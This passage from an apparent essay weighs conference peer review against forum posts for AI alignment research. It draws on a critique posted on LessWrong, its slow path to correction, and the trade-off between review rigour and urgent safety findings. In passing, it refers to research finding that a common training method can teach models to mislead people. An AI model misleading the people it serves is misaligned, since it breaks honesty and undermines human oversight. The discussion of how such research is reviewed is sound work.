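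Forum posts have no entry requirement, deadline or page limit. Chandna and colleagues posted their critique on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025. The post included parts of the disputed code, their own results and a reply from the original authors. Few conference reviews contain this much detail. But nobody has to check a post before it appears, and a good critique may get little attention if its authors aren't well known.

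### The case for relying on conference review

Conference review picks out better papers than chance would. In the simulation of ICLR 2027 described earlier, 58.5% of accepted papers belonged on the list, compared with 32% if the conference had chosen at random. Someone with time to read 20 alignment papers would do better to choose from the accepted ones than from everything people post online. Reviewers also make authors answer questions that a company's own staff might be too polite to ask. These benefits hold even if acceptance doesn't prove that a method works.

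Defenders of conferences can also point out that other researchers correct mistakes after publication. ICLR included the critique by Chandna and colleagues in its 2026 conference, a year after it published the original paper. The critics could find the problem because the original authors had released their code. If reviewers had rejected the paper, fewer people might have examined it closely.

But the correction was slow and depended on luck. The critics first contacted one of the original authors in late 2024 and published about a year later. They had little computing power, and each run took eight specialized processors about three days. Anyone who relied on the original result in the meantime had no public warning. The critics looked at the code only because they wanted to use it, and many alignment papers will never get this much attention.

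The strongest objection to stricter review is that safety findings can be urgent. If a common training method teaches models to mislead people, developers need to know before they train the next model. A reviewer who asks for another large study with participants could delay publication by months, and by then companies may have replaced the tested models.

This objection is weaker when authors post their papers online before review, as Wen and colleagues did in September 2024. Developers could read the finding about seven months before ICLR met. If the conference had asked for another experiment, only its approval would have come later. Delay does more harm when researchers wait for acceptance before sharing a result, or when officials won't act on a paper until a conference has accepted it.

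Reviewers can also raise their standards without asking for new data. A team with an urgent finding about one training setup can publish quickly if it describes the setup fully and doesn't claim that the finding holds for all RLHF. If a team has tested an oversight tool only with simulated users, a reviewer can ask it to say so in the abstract. Such changes take an afternoon, and developers can then see which experiment is still missing before anyone relies on the tool.
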